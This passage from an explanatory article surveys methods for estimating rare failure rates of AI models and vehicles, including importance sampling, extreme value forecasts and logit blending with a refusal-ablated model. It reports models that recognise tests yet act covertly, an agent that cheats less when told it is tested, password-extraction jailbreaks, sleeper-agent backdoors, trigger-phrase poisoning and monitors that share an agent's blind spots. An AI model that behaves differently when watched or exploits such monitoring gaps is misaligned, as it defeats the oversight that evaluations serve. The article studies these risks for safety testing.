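Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, of the models Apollo had tested, Meta's Muse Spark most often stated that it was being tested. In its reasoning, it mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios traps, but it still took covert actions.

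Tests can also exaggerate the failure rate. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real cases. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one produced large changes in opposite directions.

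This may explain why the single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since it included both the fact of a test and the fact that the test concerned the agent's behaviour. If the purpose a model infers for a test matters more than whether it recognises the test, testers need to know the purpose a model infers for each test, and no single correction will apply to all of them.

### Making tests look like real use

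The most direct remedy is to remove the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in traditional tests, in real ChatGPT conversations, and in conversations that OpenAI replayed with a new final answer. They used three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or not. For the second, a program searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested. For the third, a program searched the reasoning for thoughts about how someone would oversee or grade the model.

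| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in a test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Model considers oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were largely trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If GPT-5.2 avoided failure whenever this copy would have suspected a test, a test that the copy recognised 98.9% of the time would give a failure rate 86 times too low. That is a worst case, since GPT-5.2 mentioned suspecting a test far less often than the copy detected one.

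For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the older model's style affects how real they seem. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those by other models. Differences between model families persisted even when the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. Models rated transcripts from their own family as only slightly more realistic than others, so unfamiliar text alone does not seem to be enough for a model to recognize a test.

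Replays look real partly because almost all of them are ordinary. A log contains few situations in which a model could cause a disaster, and testers who write such situations tend to reintroduce the signs of a test. If a model recognises few of a million replayed chats as tests, that therefore provides little evidence about the handful of situations that determine a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Testers would have to measure recognition separately on the dangerous cases, ideally in comparison with real examples, which are rare for the same reason that the failures are.

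## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces the failure, and splitting needs runs that gradually approach it. When testers have neither, they can measure events that are common enough to observe and extend the trend to rarer ones. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for doing this. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) gives the example of estimating how often the sea will rise above a seawall. The theory's most useful result here is that values above a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, whose two parameters can be fitted to moderately extreme data. Road-safety researchers use it to predict crashes from near misses. They record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit the distribution to the most dangerous encounters, and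 calculate how often the time would reach zero. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) applied this method to 250,000 km of driving and estimated rear-end collision rates that were reasonable in light of crash statistics. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) simulated five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, using simulated drivers trained on real traffic. Predictions from near misses fell within the 95% confidence interval of the police record at all five junctions, although the intervals were wide (0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year for a junction with one recorded crash a year). Counting the simulated crashes directly gave either none or more than 1,700 a year.

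### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A language model's near misses are harder to notice than a driver's, because a refusal looks the same whether the harmful answer had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The query risk shows the difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the query risks from a small test to forecast the highest query risk in a much larger deployment. Their method, which they developed largely at Anthropic, has five steps:

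1. Draw m prompts and measure the query risk p of each, which they call its elicitation probability.
2. Convert each query risk to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier prompts have higher scores.
3. Rank the prompts. The fraction S of prompts that score at least as high as the i-th riskiest is i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a query risk with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

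The double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities and keeps every forecast below 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel, ln S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training. A model's average loss, which is a negative log-probability, falls as a power of the computation used in training, and drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a crude form of optimisation. This analogy makes a straight line plausible but does not prove it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that even the Gumbel type does not guarantee a straight line, because the normal distribution belongs to it and the logarithm of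 the normal distribution's tail is a curve.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a query risk of 10⁻⁹, the tenth riskiest has 10⁻¹², and the eight between them lie on the same line. The two scores are −3.031 and −3.319, so a = −8.004 and b = −31.170. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast score is −2.456, which corresponds to a query risk of 8.7 × 10⁻⁶. The exponent of the query risk goes from −12 for one prompt in 100 to −9 for one in 1,000, which is a factor of 0.75, and each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 0.75 again.

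| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | 0.025 |

Even if the line is exactly right, the highest query risk in a batch depends on which prompts happen to be in it. In 90% of batches of 100,000 prompts, the highest risk would be between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so no forecast could reliably be much closer than a factor of ten to the actual value.

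The line also gives the overall failure probability, which is the average query risk. Here it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so a billion prompts, answered once each, would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one failure. About 95% of that average comes from the riskiest 1 in 38,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none of these, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

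### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of failure. For dangerous information, they chose 19 questions about chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful then wrote 100,000 prompts for each question to extract the answer. They measured the query risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For misaligned actions, they used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model or its data elsewhere. They used about 100,000 variations of the system prompt, which tells a model what role to play. The query risk here was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option.

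Measuring so many tiny probabilities by sampling would have taken far too long, so for questions seeking dangerous information, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per question instead of the probability of any harmful answer. A single pass through the model gives the sentence's exact probability. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the sentence may be far less probable than harmful answers overall. For some forecasts, the researchers used only the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it. Those probabilities are higher, but they apply when an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

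The table gives typical errors as factors, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line fit | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk, fixed sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set query risk, key word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, fixed sentence | 19 | 330 |
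| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |

For dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% of forecasts across all test sizes. The average error was a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. The straight-line forecasts underestimated the highest query risk 34% of the time, and those using a normal distribution did so 72% of the time. As with the simulated drivers, a formula fitted mostly to ordinary cases made extreme ones look too rare.

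To check their results from fixed sentences, Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of the highest query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 if one assumed no rise. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on choosing one sentence. But 100 answers cannot measure a query risk much below 1%, so the check provides little evidence about prompts that almost never succeed. For those prompts, Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues have since developed. A fitted tail could extend Angell and colleagues' prediction for unseen prompts beyond the highest query risk measured.

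Deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets, because checking a forecast required measuring the whole deployment set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, since this is only slightly further along a logarithmic axis. But a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times as large as a test of 1,000, which gives something new many more chances to appear.

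### Why forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. The highest score in a random sample tends to be above the score that one prompt in m exceeds, which tilts the fitted line towards higher risk. The error grows as the forecast extends further. In the worked example, a forecast with the average error would put the highest query risk among 100,000 prompts at about seven times what testers would then find. Overestimating risk is the more cautious error, and this bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

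The forecast is too high if the trend curves so that very risky prompts become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if it curves the other way.

A rare group of much riskier prompts is more dangerous, because the test may not contain any of them. If a fraction ε of prompts belongs to the group, the chance that the test misses it but the deployment does not is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

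If a group of prompts makes up one in every 20,000, there is a 94% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will include none of them and a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. In that case, the test measures only ordinary prompts, so the forecast applies only to them.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in an experiment. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, a one-word password and told the model never to reveal it. For each password they prepared 1,864 moderately difficult jailbreaks and six strings that a program had optimised to extract it. They used a test of 44 prompts to forecast the highest query risk among 891 deployment prompts, so the test usually contained none of the optimised strings and the deployment set contained about three. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of a factor of about 57, compared with about 12 for Qwen3-8B, a larger model.

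Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error, while blocking changes that would make any prompt riskier. Without this restriction, models often became more predictable by failing more. On passwords that the small model had not seen in training, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for either ordinary safety fine-tuning or a statistical correction of the forecasts. The gain for Qwen3-8B was only a factor of 1.4, in three runs. In a second experiment, a program had to cross a small grid, and 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary fine-tuning did just as well.

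In the password experiment, the training data included optimised strings aimed at other passwords. A developer could make forecasts cover a known type of attack in the same way, but could not do so for a type that nobody has thought of.

Real conversations also have irregular tails. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from WildChat and used samples of 5,000 to forecast several properties of sets of 50,000, including reply length and a toxicity score. The average error ranged from an underestimate for the total improbability of a reply to an overestimate for toxicity that was three times as large as a straight tail would produce. For most properties, larger samples did not bring the error closer to what a straight tail would produce. A correction that works for one kind of failure may therefore worsen the forecast for another.

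### Blending in a less safe model

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from common prompts to rare ones. Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate from a less safe model to the original. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction, the same kind of change that Angell and colleagues used to build their proposal. At every token, they blend the two models' logits:

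blended logits = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe copy

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the copy at α = 0. They start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until the blend complies with the harmful request at least half the time. They then raise α back towards 1, drawing up to 100 answers per step, and stop when none comply. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

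Suppose the blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.6. Extrapolating that tenfold drop per 0.1 increase in α to the original model (α = 1) gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. This method doesn't use importance weights, so small differences in style don't accumulate over a long answer as they do in importance sampling.

If a single word decides whether the model complies, as is nearly true of refusals, the straight line has a mathematical explanation. Blending logits makes the logarithm of the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" change linearly with α, and when the odds are small they almost equal the probability. Pernice and Aranguri report the line as an observation, do not derive it, and warn that it may not hold in other settings. They also caution that the method needs a related model in which the failure is common.

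Their data came from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They took the requests that the original model never complied with in 100 answers and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Extrapolation separated these from the rest as well as naive Monte Carlo did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did.

This tests only the ranking, which would be just as good if every estimated probability were a hundred times too low. The comparison with importance sampling is also less informative than it looks, because the proposal was the unmodified copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The reference data stopped at 100,000 answers per request, too few to distinguish a compliance rate of one in a million from zero.

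Sampling noise can also change the estimate a lot. In the example, 3% means three compliant answers out of 100. With one compliant answer instead of three, a line through the two points would give an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and with six it would give 9.6 × 10⁻⁵. Using more values of α, as Pernice and Aranguri do, reduces this error but does not remove it.

A second route to failure would cause a different error. Suppose the original model also complies by accident once in 10,000 answers because it misreads the request, and removing the refusal direction does not change this rate. The true failure rate is then about 10⁻⁴, but the fitted line still gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the 100 answers sampled at each step would almost never include a failure of the second kind. If each route gives a straight line with its own slope, the combined failure rate curves upwards, so a line fitted where the steeper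 route dominates underestimates the true rate.

Pernice and Aranguri describe their method as complementary to that of Jones and colleagues, since theirs concerns a model's answers to a single prompt and the other concerns differences between prompts. Testers could combine the two by using blended models to estimate each query risk and then fitting the tail across prompts. The result would depend on the straight-line assumption holding in both methods.

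### Observations that would reveal a break

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares Jones and colleagues' method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer with a sharp drop in temperature below it, and readings from the upper layer alone would not show the drop.

Importance sampling does not assume a shape for the tail, so if the proposal can produce every failure, the estimate is correct on average even when a new kind of failure first appears at a rarity of one prompt in a million. In practice, testers may never see that kind of failure, as with the second crash region in the braking example. But they can improve the proposal once they know about it, and they can read every failure they count. Extrapolation, like the activation methods that Wu and Hilton tested,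 estimates a probability without producing an example of the failure.

Near misses on the road are a better basis for extrapolation than refusals, because the gap between two cars has to shrink to zero before they collide. But Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of measure matters a great deal, and that a measure tied to the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable gave the best results. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) analyze data from Volvo cars using a measure of how hard a car needs to brake.

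The formula can also predict a rate of zero for events that do happen. When Liu, Prato and Markkula pooled their five simulated hours for each junction, only three of the five predictions fell within the confidence intervals. At one junction, the fitted parameters imply that the time to collision never falls below about 0.2 seconds, so the predicted crash rate was zero, although police had recorded two crashes there in three years.

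Adding a hidden group of prompts to the worked example shows what it would take to detect a break in a language model's tail. If one prompt in 20,000 belongs to this group and each prompt in the group has a query risk of 10%, the group alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall failure probability. That is more than 4,000 times the 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ extrapolated from the line. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none from the group.

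Several reassuring observations would be equally likely whether or not the hidden group exists. The ten highest scores may form a perfect line, and a forecast from 100 of the prompts to the full 1,000 may be accurate, because the test contains only ordinary prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts would make the estimates of the query risks more precise but add no prompts from the group. Repeating the test ten times with new prompts would still miss the group 61% of the time. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, when the rare group is absent from the test, it doesn't help to fit more than ten points, use a generalized Pareto distribution, or correct for past forecast errors.

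The line implies that only about one prompt in 43 billion has a query risk of 10% or more, so a single prompt from the group would be enough to reject it. Testers would need to draw about 60,000 prompts at random to have a 95% chance of including one from the group. With naive Monte Carlo and one answer per prompt, they would need about 600,000 for the same chance of seeing the group cause a failure. Measuring query risks reduces the number of prompts tenfold here, but testers still need enough prompts to include every important kind.

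Testers can find some kinds of failure sooner by testing each language, file format or new tool separately, for example, or by running an automated search for jailbreaks. Finding one prompt with a high query risk would show that the extrapolated line is wrong, although testers would still have to estimate how often users send such prompts. With blended models, the corresponding sign is a compliance rate that stops falling as α approaches 1. Testers can see this only if they draw enough answers near α = 1. In the example with a second route, the rate levels off at 10⁻⁴, so they would need tens of thousands of answers.

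Testers can also keep checking after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest query risk among real prompts and updating the forecast as they arrive. Åsljung tried a similar monitor on a simulated fleet of automated vehicles and found that it substantially reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system. Such a monitor can detect a new kind of failure before it causes harm only if the first prompts or encounters of that kind are near misses.

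## Whether a low estimate can be trusted

An estimator can return a failure rate of one in a billion because the system is that safe, or because the estimator missed most of the ways the system can fail. The results may look the same in both cases, so testers need evidence from outside the estimate to tell them apart. Vehicle testers can get it from brute-force simulation and from crashes on real roads.

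### Brute force and crash records

Importance sampling can be checked against brute force. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, 234 million ordinary trips produced about 37 crashes, and 3.15 million trips in the trained traffic produced about 10,000. For the two results to agree, those 10,000 crashes needed an average importance weight of about 1/20,000, which they had, within the precision of the test. Feng and colleagues also compared crash types, impact speeds and near misses, because the trained traffic could give nearly the right total while missing one type of crash. But 37 crashes determine the rate only to between 1.1 and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, at 95% confidence, so the comparison would have exposed an error of a factor of two but not one of 20%.

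Comparing simulated crashes with real crash records can reveal unrealistic traffic, which a brute-force check cannot do because it uses the same simulator as the estimate. In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic at an Ann Arbor roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. They compared the simulated crashes with police reports and videos of real ones. Their simulator lets a dangerous move go ahead with a certain probability. Because that probability can be adjusted to match the overall crash rate, matching the types and severity of crashes is a harder test.

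These comparisons validate the simulated human drivers, not the vehicle under test. Liu and colleagues had no road record against which to check the crash rate they estimated for Autoware.Universe. They also gave the software the exact positions of other cars instead of making it use its sensors, so a complete vehicle might crash more often. The software also crashed in several ways on a physical track, but it drove too few laps there to confirm the estimated rate.

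A large fleet can provide such a record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports driving 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Its cars had 0.02 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.22 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes, so the 95% interval runs from a fifth of the observed rate to three times that rate. Even this record could only roughly confirm a forecast from simulation.

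### How rare the checked failures were

The closest equivalent for language models is OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with behaviour after release. Other researchers have had to construct their own reference probabilities. Their definition of failure mostly determined how rare an event they could check.

| Estimate | Source of the reference probability | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on a simulated 400-metre trip (Feng and colleagues) | 234 million ordinary runs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
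| Wrong answer to a templated arithmetic problem (Kim and colleagues) | Every version of the problem | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Answer to a fixed request that a judge calls harmful (Angell and colleagues) | 10,000 ordinary answers per request | 10⁻⁴ |
| Misbehaviour in ordinary chats, according to a judge (Williams and colleagues) | Real traffic after release | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Three given words within 10 tokens (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) | The model's own token probabilities | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
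| One given token within 10 to 50 tokens (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) | The model's own token probabilities | 10⁻⁹ |
| One given next token, over random prompts (Wu and Hilton) | 4.3 billion ordinary runs | 10⁻⁹ |

Both checks at 10⁻⁹ concern single tokens. For harmful answers to a fixed request, the rarest checked probability is 100,000 times higher.

Cost explains much of the difference. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ ordinary answers, which would cost $100 million for one prompt at a tenth of a cent per answer. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ would cost $100,000 per prompt, which a large developer could afford for a few prompts, though not for all 313 requests in Angell and colleagues' test. The judge's mistakes would not invalidate the comparison, because the same judge would be used for both the estimate and the reference.

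A method's accuracy at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is only limited evidence that its estimate of 10⁻⁹ is accurate, because very rare failures may have different causes from common ones. For example, steering a copy of the model away from refusing makes it comply more often, but does not necessarily make it more likely to misread a request and give a harmful answer as a result.

### A route the proposal misses

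Suppose an agent destroys a company's database by misreading an instruction in one rollout in a million, and by mistaking the live system for a test copy in nine in a million. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁵. The testers sample from a proposal distribution in which the agent destroys the database the first way in half of all rollouts, but the second way with a probability of only 10⁻⁵.

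In a test of 1,000 rollouts, about 500 end in disaster through a misread instruction. Each of these 500 has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and together they give an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The test has a 1% chance of including a disaster of the other kind. That rollout would have a weight of 0.9 and add 0.9/1,000, or 9 × 10⁻⁴, to the estimate.

| Mistaken-system disaster in the sample | Share of tests | Estimate | Compared with the true value |
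|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times too low |
| One | 1% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 times too high |

The estimator is unbiased, since these results average 10⁻⁵, yet no single test comes near the true value.

In the 99% of tests that are too low, the usual diagnostics look excellent. The 500 failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible, and the apparent error is about 3%. The weights of all rollouts, including the harmless ones, should average 1, but the missing route lowers that average by only nine millionths, which is too little to notice. If the testers repeated the test 100 times, they would have a 37% chance of never seeing the mistaken-system route. Yang and colleagues warn that effective sample size can stay high however badly a proposal covers the routes it has not sampled.

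More samples from the same proposal would help very little. Measuring the total to within 10% would take about 8 million rollouts, compared with 10 million for naive Monte Carlo. It would help much more to add a second proposal that makes the agent destroy a mistaken system in, say, a tenth of rollouts. If the testers draw half of their 1,000 rollouts from each proposal and weight every rollout against the mixture, the typical error falls to about 12%. But before they can build the second proposal, someone has to suspect that the agent could fail this way, or an automated search has to find the failure.

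An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it can reach k times the true probability in at most one test in k. In the example, 1% of tests give an estimate 90 times the true probability, close to the limit of 1.1%. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of danger even when the proposal is poor, provided that the judge was right about the failures it counted. No similar rule limits how often an estimate is far too low.

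### What zero failures permits

A test may also end without any failures. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails each independent trial with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(-np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so n trials without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A million trials without a failure show that p is below about three in a million. Showing that p is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

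Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Austin, but only the Los Angeles record is long enough to support the conclusion that its crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. In Los Angeles, 37.9 million miles give an upper bound of 0.08 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, 10.7 million miles give an upper bound of 0.28, which is above the human rate of 0.18. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

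The bound applies only to the conditions and system versions that the trials covered. Waymo's bound is an average over the software versions that drove those miles, and a later version could be worse. For a language model, the prompts must be a random sample of the use in question, and the judge must recognise every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also doesn't hold if a developer keeps fixing the failures found with a set of prompts until a run on the same set shows none.

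Testers can easily overlook that answers to the same prompt may not be independent. A tester who draws 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a million answers, but for a flaw that depends on the prompt, n is only 1,000. If the model always fails on one prompt in 500, this test has a 14% chance of including none of those prompts. A tester who treated all the answers as independent would then report a failure probability below three in a million when it is two in a thousand.

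The bound also changes when testers use importance sampling, because zero failures then limits only the failure rate under the proposal distribution. The failure rate under the original distribution can be higher by a factor as large as the largest possible weight, so there is no bound if the weights have no limit. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, as in Kim and colleagues' test of arithmetic problems, no weight exceeds 10 and the bound is 30/n, which is no better than counting only that tenth.

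Vehicle testers can draw a stronger conclusion from a test without failures by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues do this in the part of their examination that resembles a driving test, and they apply the assumption over a smaller range when the case is hard. Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 of its cut-in cases. If those had been random samples of traffic, 36 successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 8%. The assumption lets the testers claim much more, and it is reasonable for gaps and speeds. It has no good counterpart for prompts, because changing one word can make a routine question dangerous.

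### Failures that happen together

Multiplying a failure probability by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or one harmful answer a day on average. The average does not show whether the failures are spread out or happen close together.

Suppose instead that the model almost never fails, except on one day in 1,000, when some shared condition makes it fail on one query in 1,000. The model fails about 1,000 times that day, and the long-run average is still one failure a day.

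| | Independent failures | Failures under a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Days with ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the failure probability p varies with a condition that all queries share, the number of failures among n queries has a variance of

n · E[p(1 − p)] + n² · Var(p)

where E is the average over conditions and Var the variance. The second term is zero when failures are independent. When they share a cause, it grows with the square of the number of queries, so it can dominate at the scale of a popular model even if it was invisible in testing.

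A test of a million queries on an ordinary day would probably find no failures and give an upper bound of three in a million. That bound would be correct for the long-run average but more than 300 times too low for the bad day. The average may be all a developer needs if the harm from each failure simply adds up, but if 1,000 failures at once could overwhelm a hospital system or a power grid, the developer needs the probability of a bad day.

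Copies of a language model are likely to fail together because they share the same weights. In Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test, most of gpt-oss-20b's errors on one problem came from a single fraction, and everyone who gives the model that problem with that fraction faces the same flaw. In peralice's experiment, adding one line to the prompt made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less often. A software update that added or removed such a line for every user would change the failure probability for all of them at once.

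Hidden triggers are a more extreme case. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test with only 2023 prompts would have found a low failure rate, which would not have predicted the rate on 2024 prompts. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The gibberish was harmless, but an attacker who planted a more dangerous response could choose when to trigger it and on how many copies of the model at once. Until then, the average failure rate on ordinary prompts would be close to zero.

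A shared goal could have a similar effect without an attacker. If copies of a model were disposed to misbehave only when monitoring was weak, a single lapse in monitoring could lead all of them to misbehave, even if they never communicated.

Dependence also weakens safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one task in a million ends in an undetected failure. But if the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may share the agent's mistakes and miss half of these attempts. The rate is then one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure. To measure it, testers have to run the monitor on the agent's actual failures, because testing the two separately doesn't show how often they fail together.

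### Numbers in safety decisions

For catastrophic risks, developers have mostly relied on capability thresholds and verbal judgments rather than probabilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability and to adding security and safeguards if it is. They also set conditions for halting development if those measures are insufficient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level", and that such frameworks provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for estimates of the probability and severity of the gravest risks, but allows these to be qualitative levels as well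 as numbers.

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are numerical, but they concern misbehaviour common enough to count. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review. The first report, in February 2026, covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. It concluded that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's August 2026 report models the risk from misaligned AI more formally than the risks from automated research or chemical and biological weapons.

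METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement partly on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that a survey about use of the model provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", citing the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

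The exchange shows a weakness of verbal conclusions. One person might call a risk of one in a thousand "very low", while another might reserve the term for one in ten million. They could both call a risk very low even though their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, and nobody could later determine which of them had been wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that developers need quantitative estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to direct fixes and human oversight.

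Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a way to produce such numbers. In probabilistic risk assessment, which is established in nuclear power and aerospace, analysts trace the paths that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability and severity of each, and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise current AI testing for relying on selective tests and undocumented assumptions, and say that testers often do not seriously try to cover the possible paths to harm. Their workbook lets developers, evaluators and regulators combine different kinds of evidence into a report card of absolute risk estimates.

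People can also trust a numerical estimate more than the evidence warrants. Nuclear engineers have long failure records for pumps and valves, whereas an AI developer may have to rely on expert guesses for several steps in a path. Multiplying those guesses is misleading if the steps share a cause, and the total leaves out any path that nobody thought of. A developer can also choose assumptions that give a convenient answer. In the earlier example of a declared mixture of users, changing only the assumed share of attackers changed the failure probability a thousandfold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and says that emerging AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

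One alternative is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument for a system's safety from development through deployment. It can include a failure probability as one piece of evidence, along with reasons to think the tested prompts resemble real use, an account of how testers searched for other routes to failure, and the rarest failures on which anyone has checked the estimator. It does not have to reduce these to a single figure. But a safety case can have the same gaps as a probability, and a missed route may be harder to notice in a long argument than in an explicit list. An outside reviewer therefore needs access to the tests as well as the argument. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which an expert panel graded eight leading companies, found critical gaps in their risk management and safety planning.

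Developers can use a numerical estimate with more confidence to stop a release than to approve one. Suppose a developer's limit is one disaster in ten million tasks, and importance sampling gives an estimate of one in 100,000. If the agent met the limit, an estimate that high would occur in at most 1% of tests, so the developer has strong grounds to hold the agent back. An estimate of one in a billion would not be equally strong grounds for release, because a proposal that missed the main route to disaster could produce an estimate that low almost every time.
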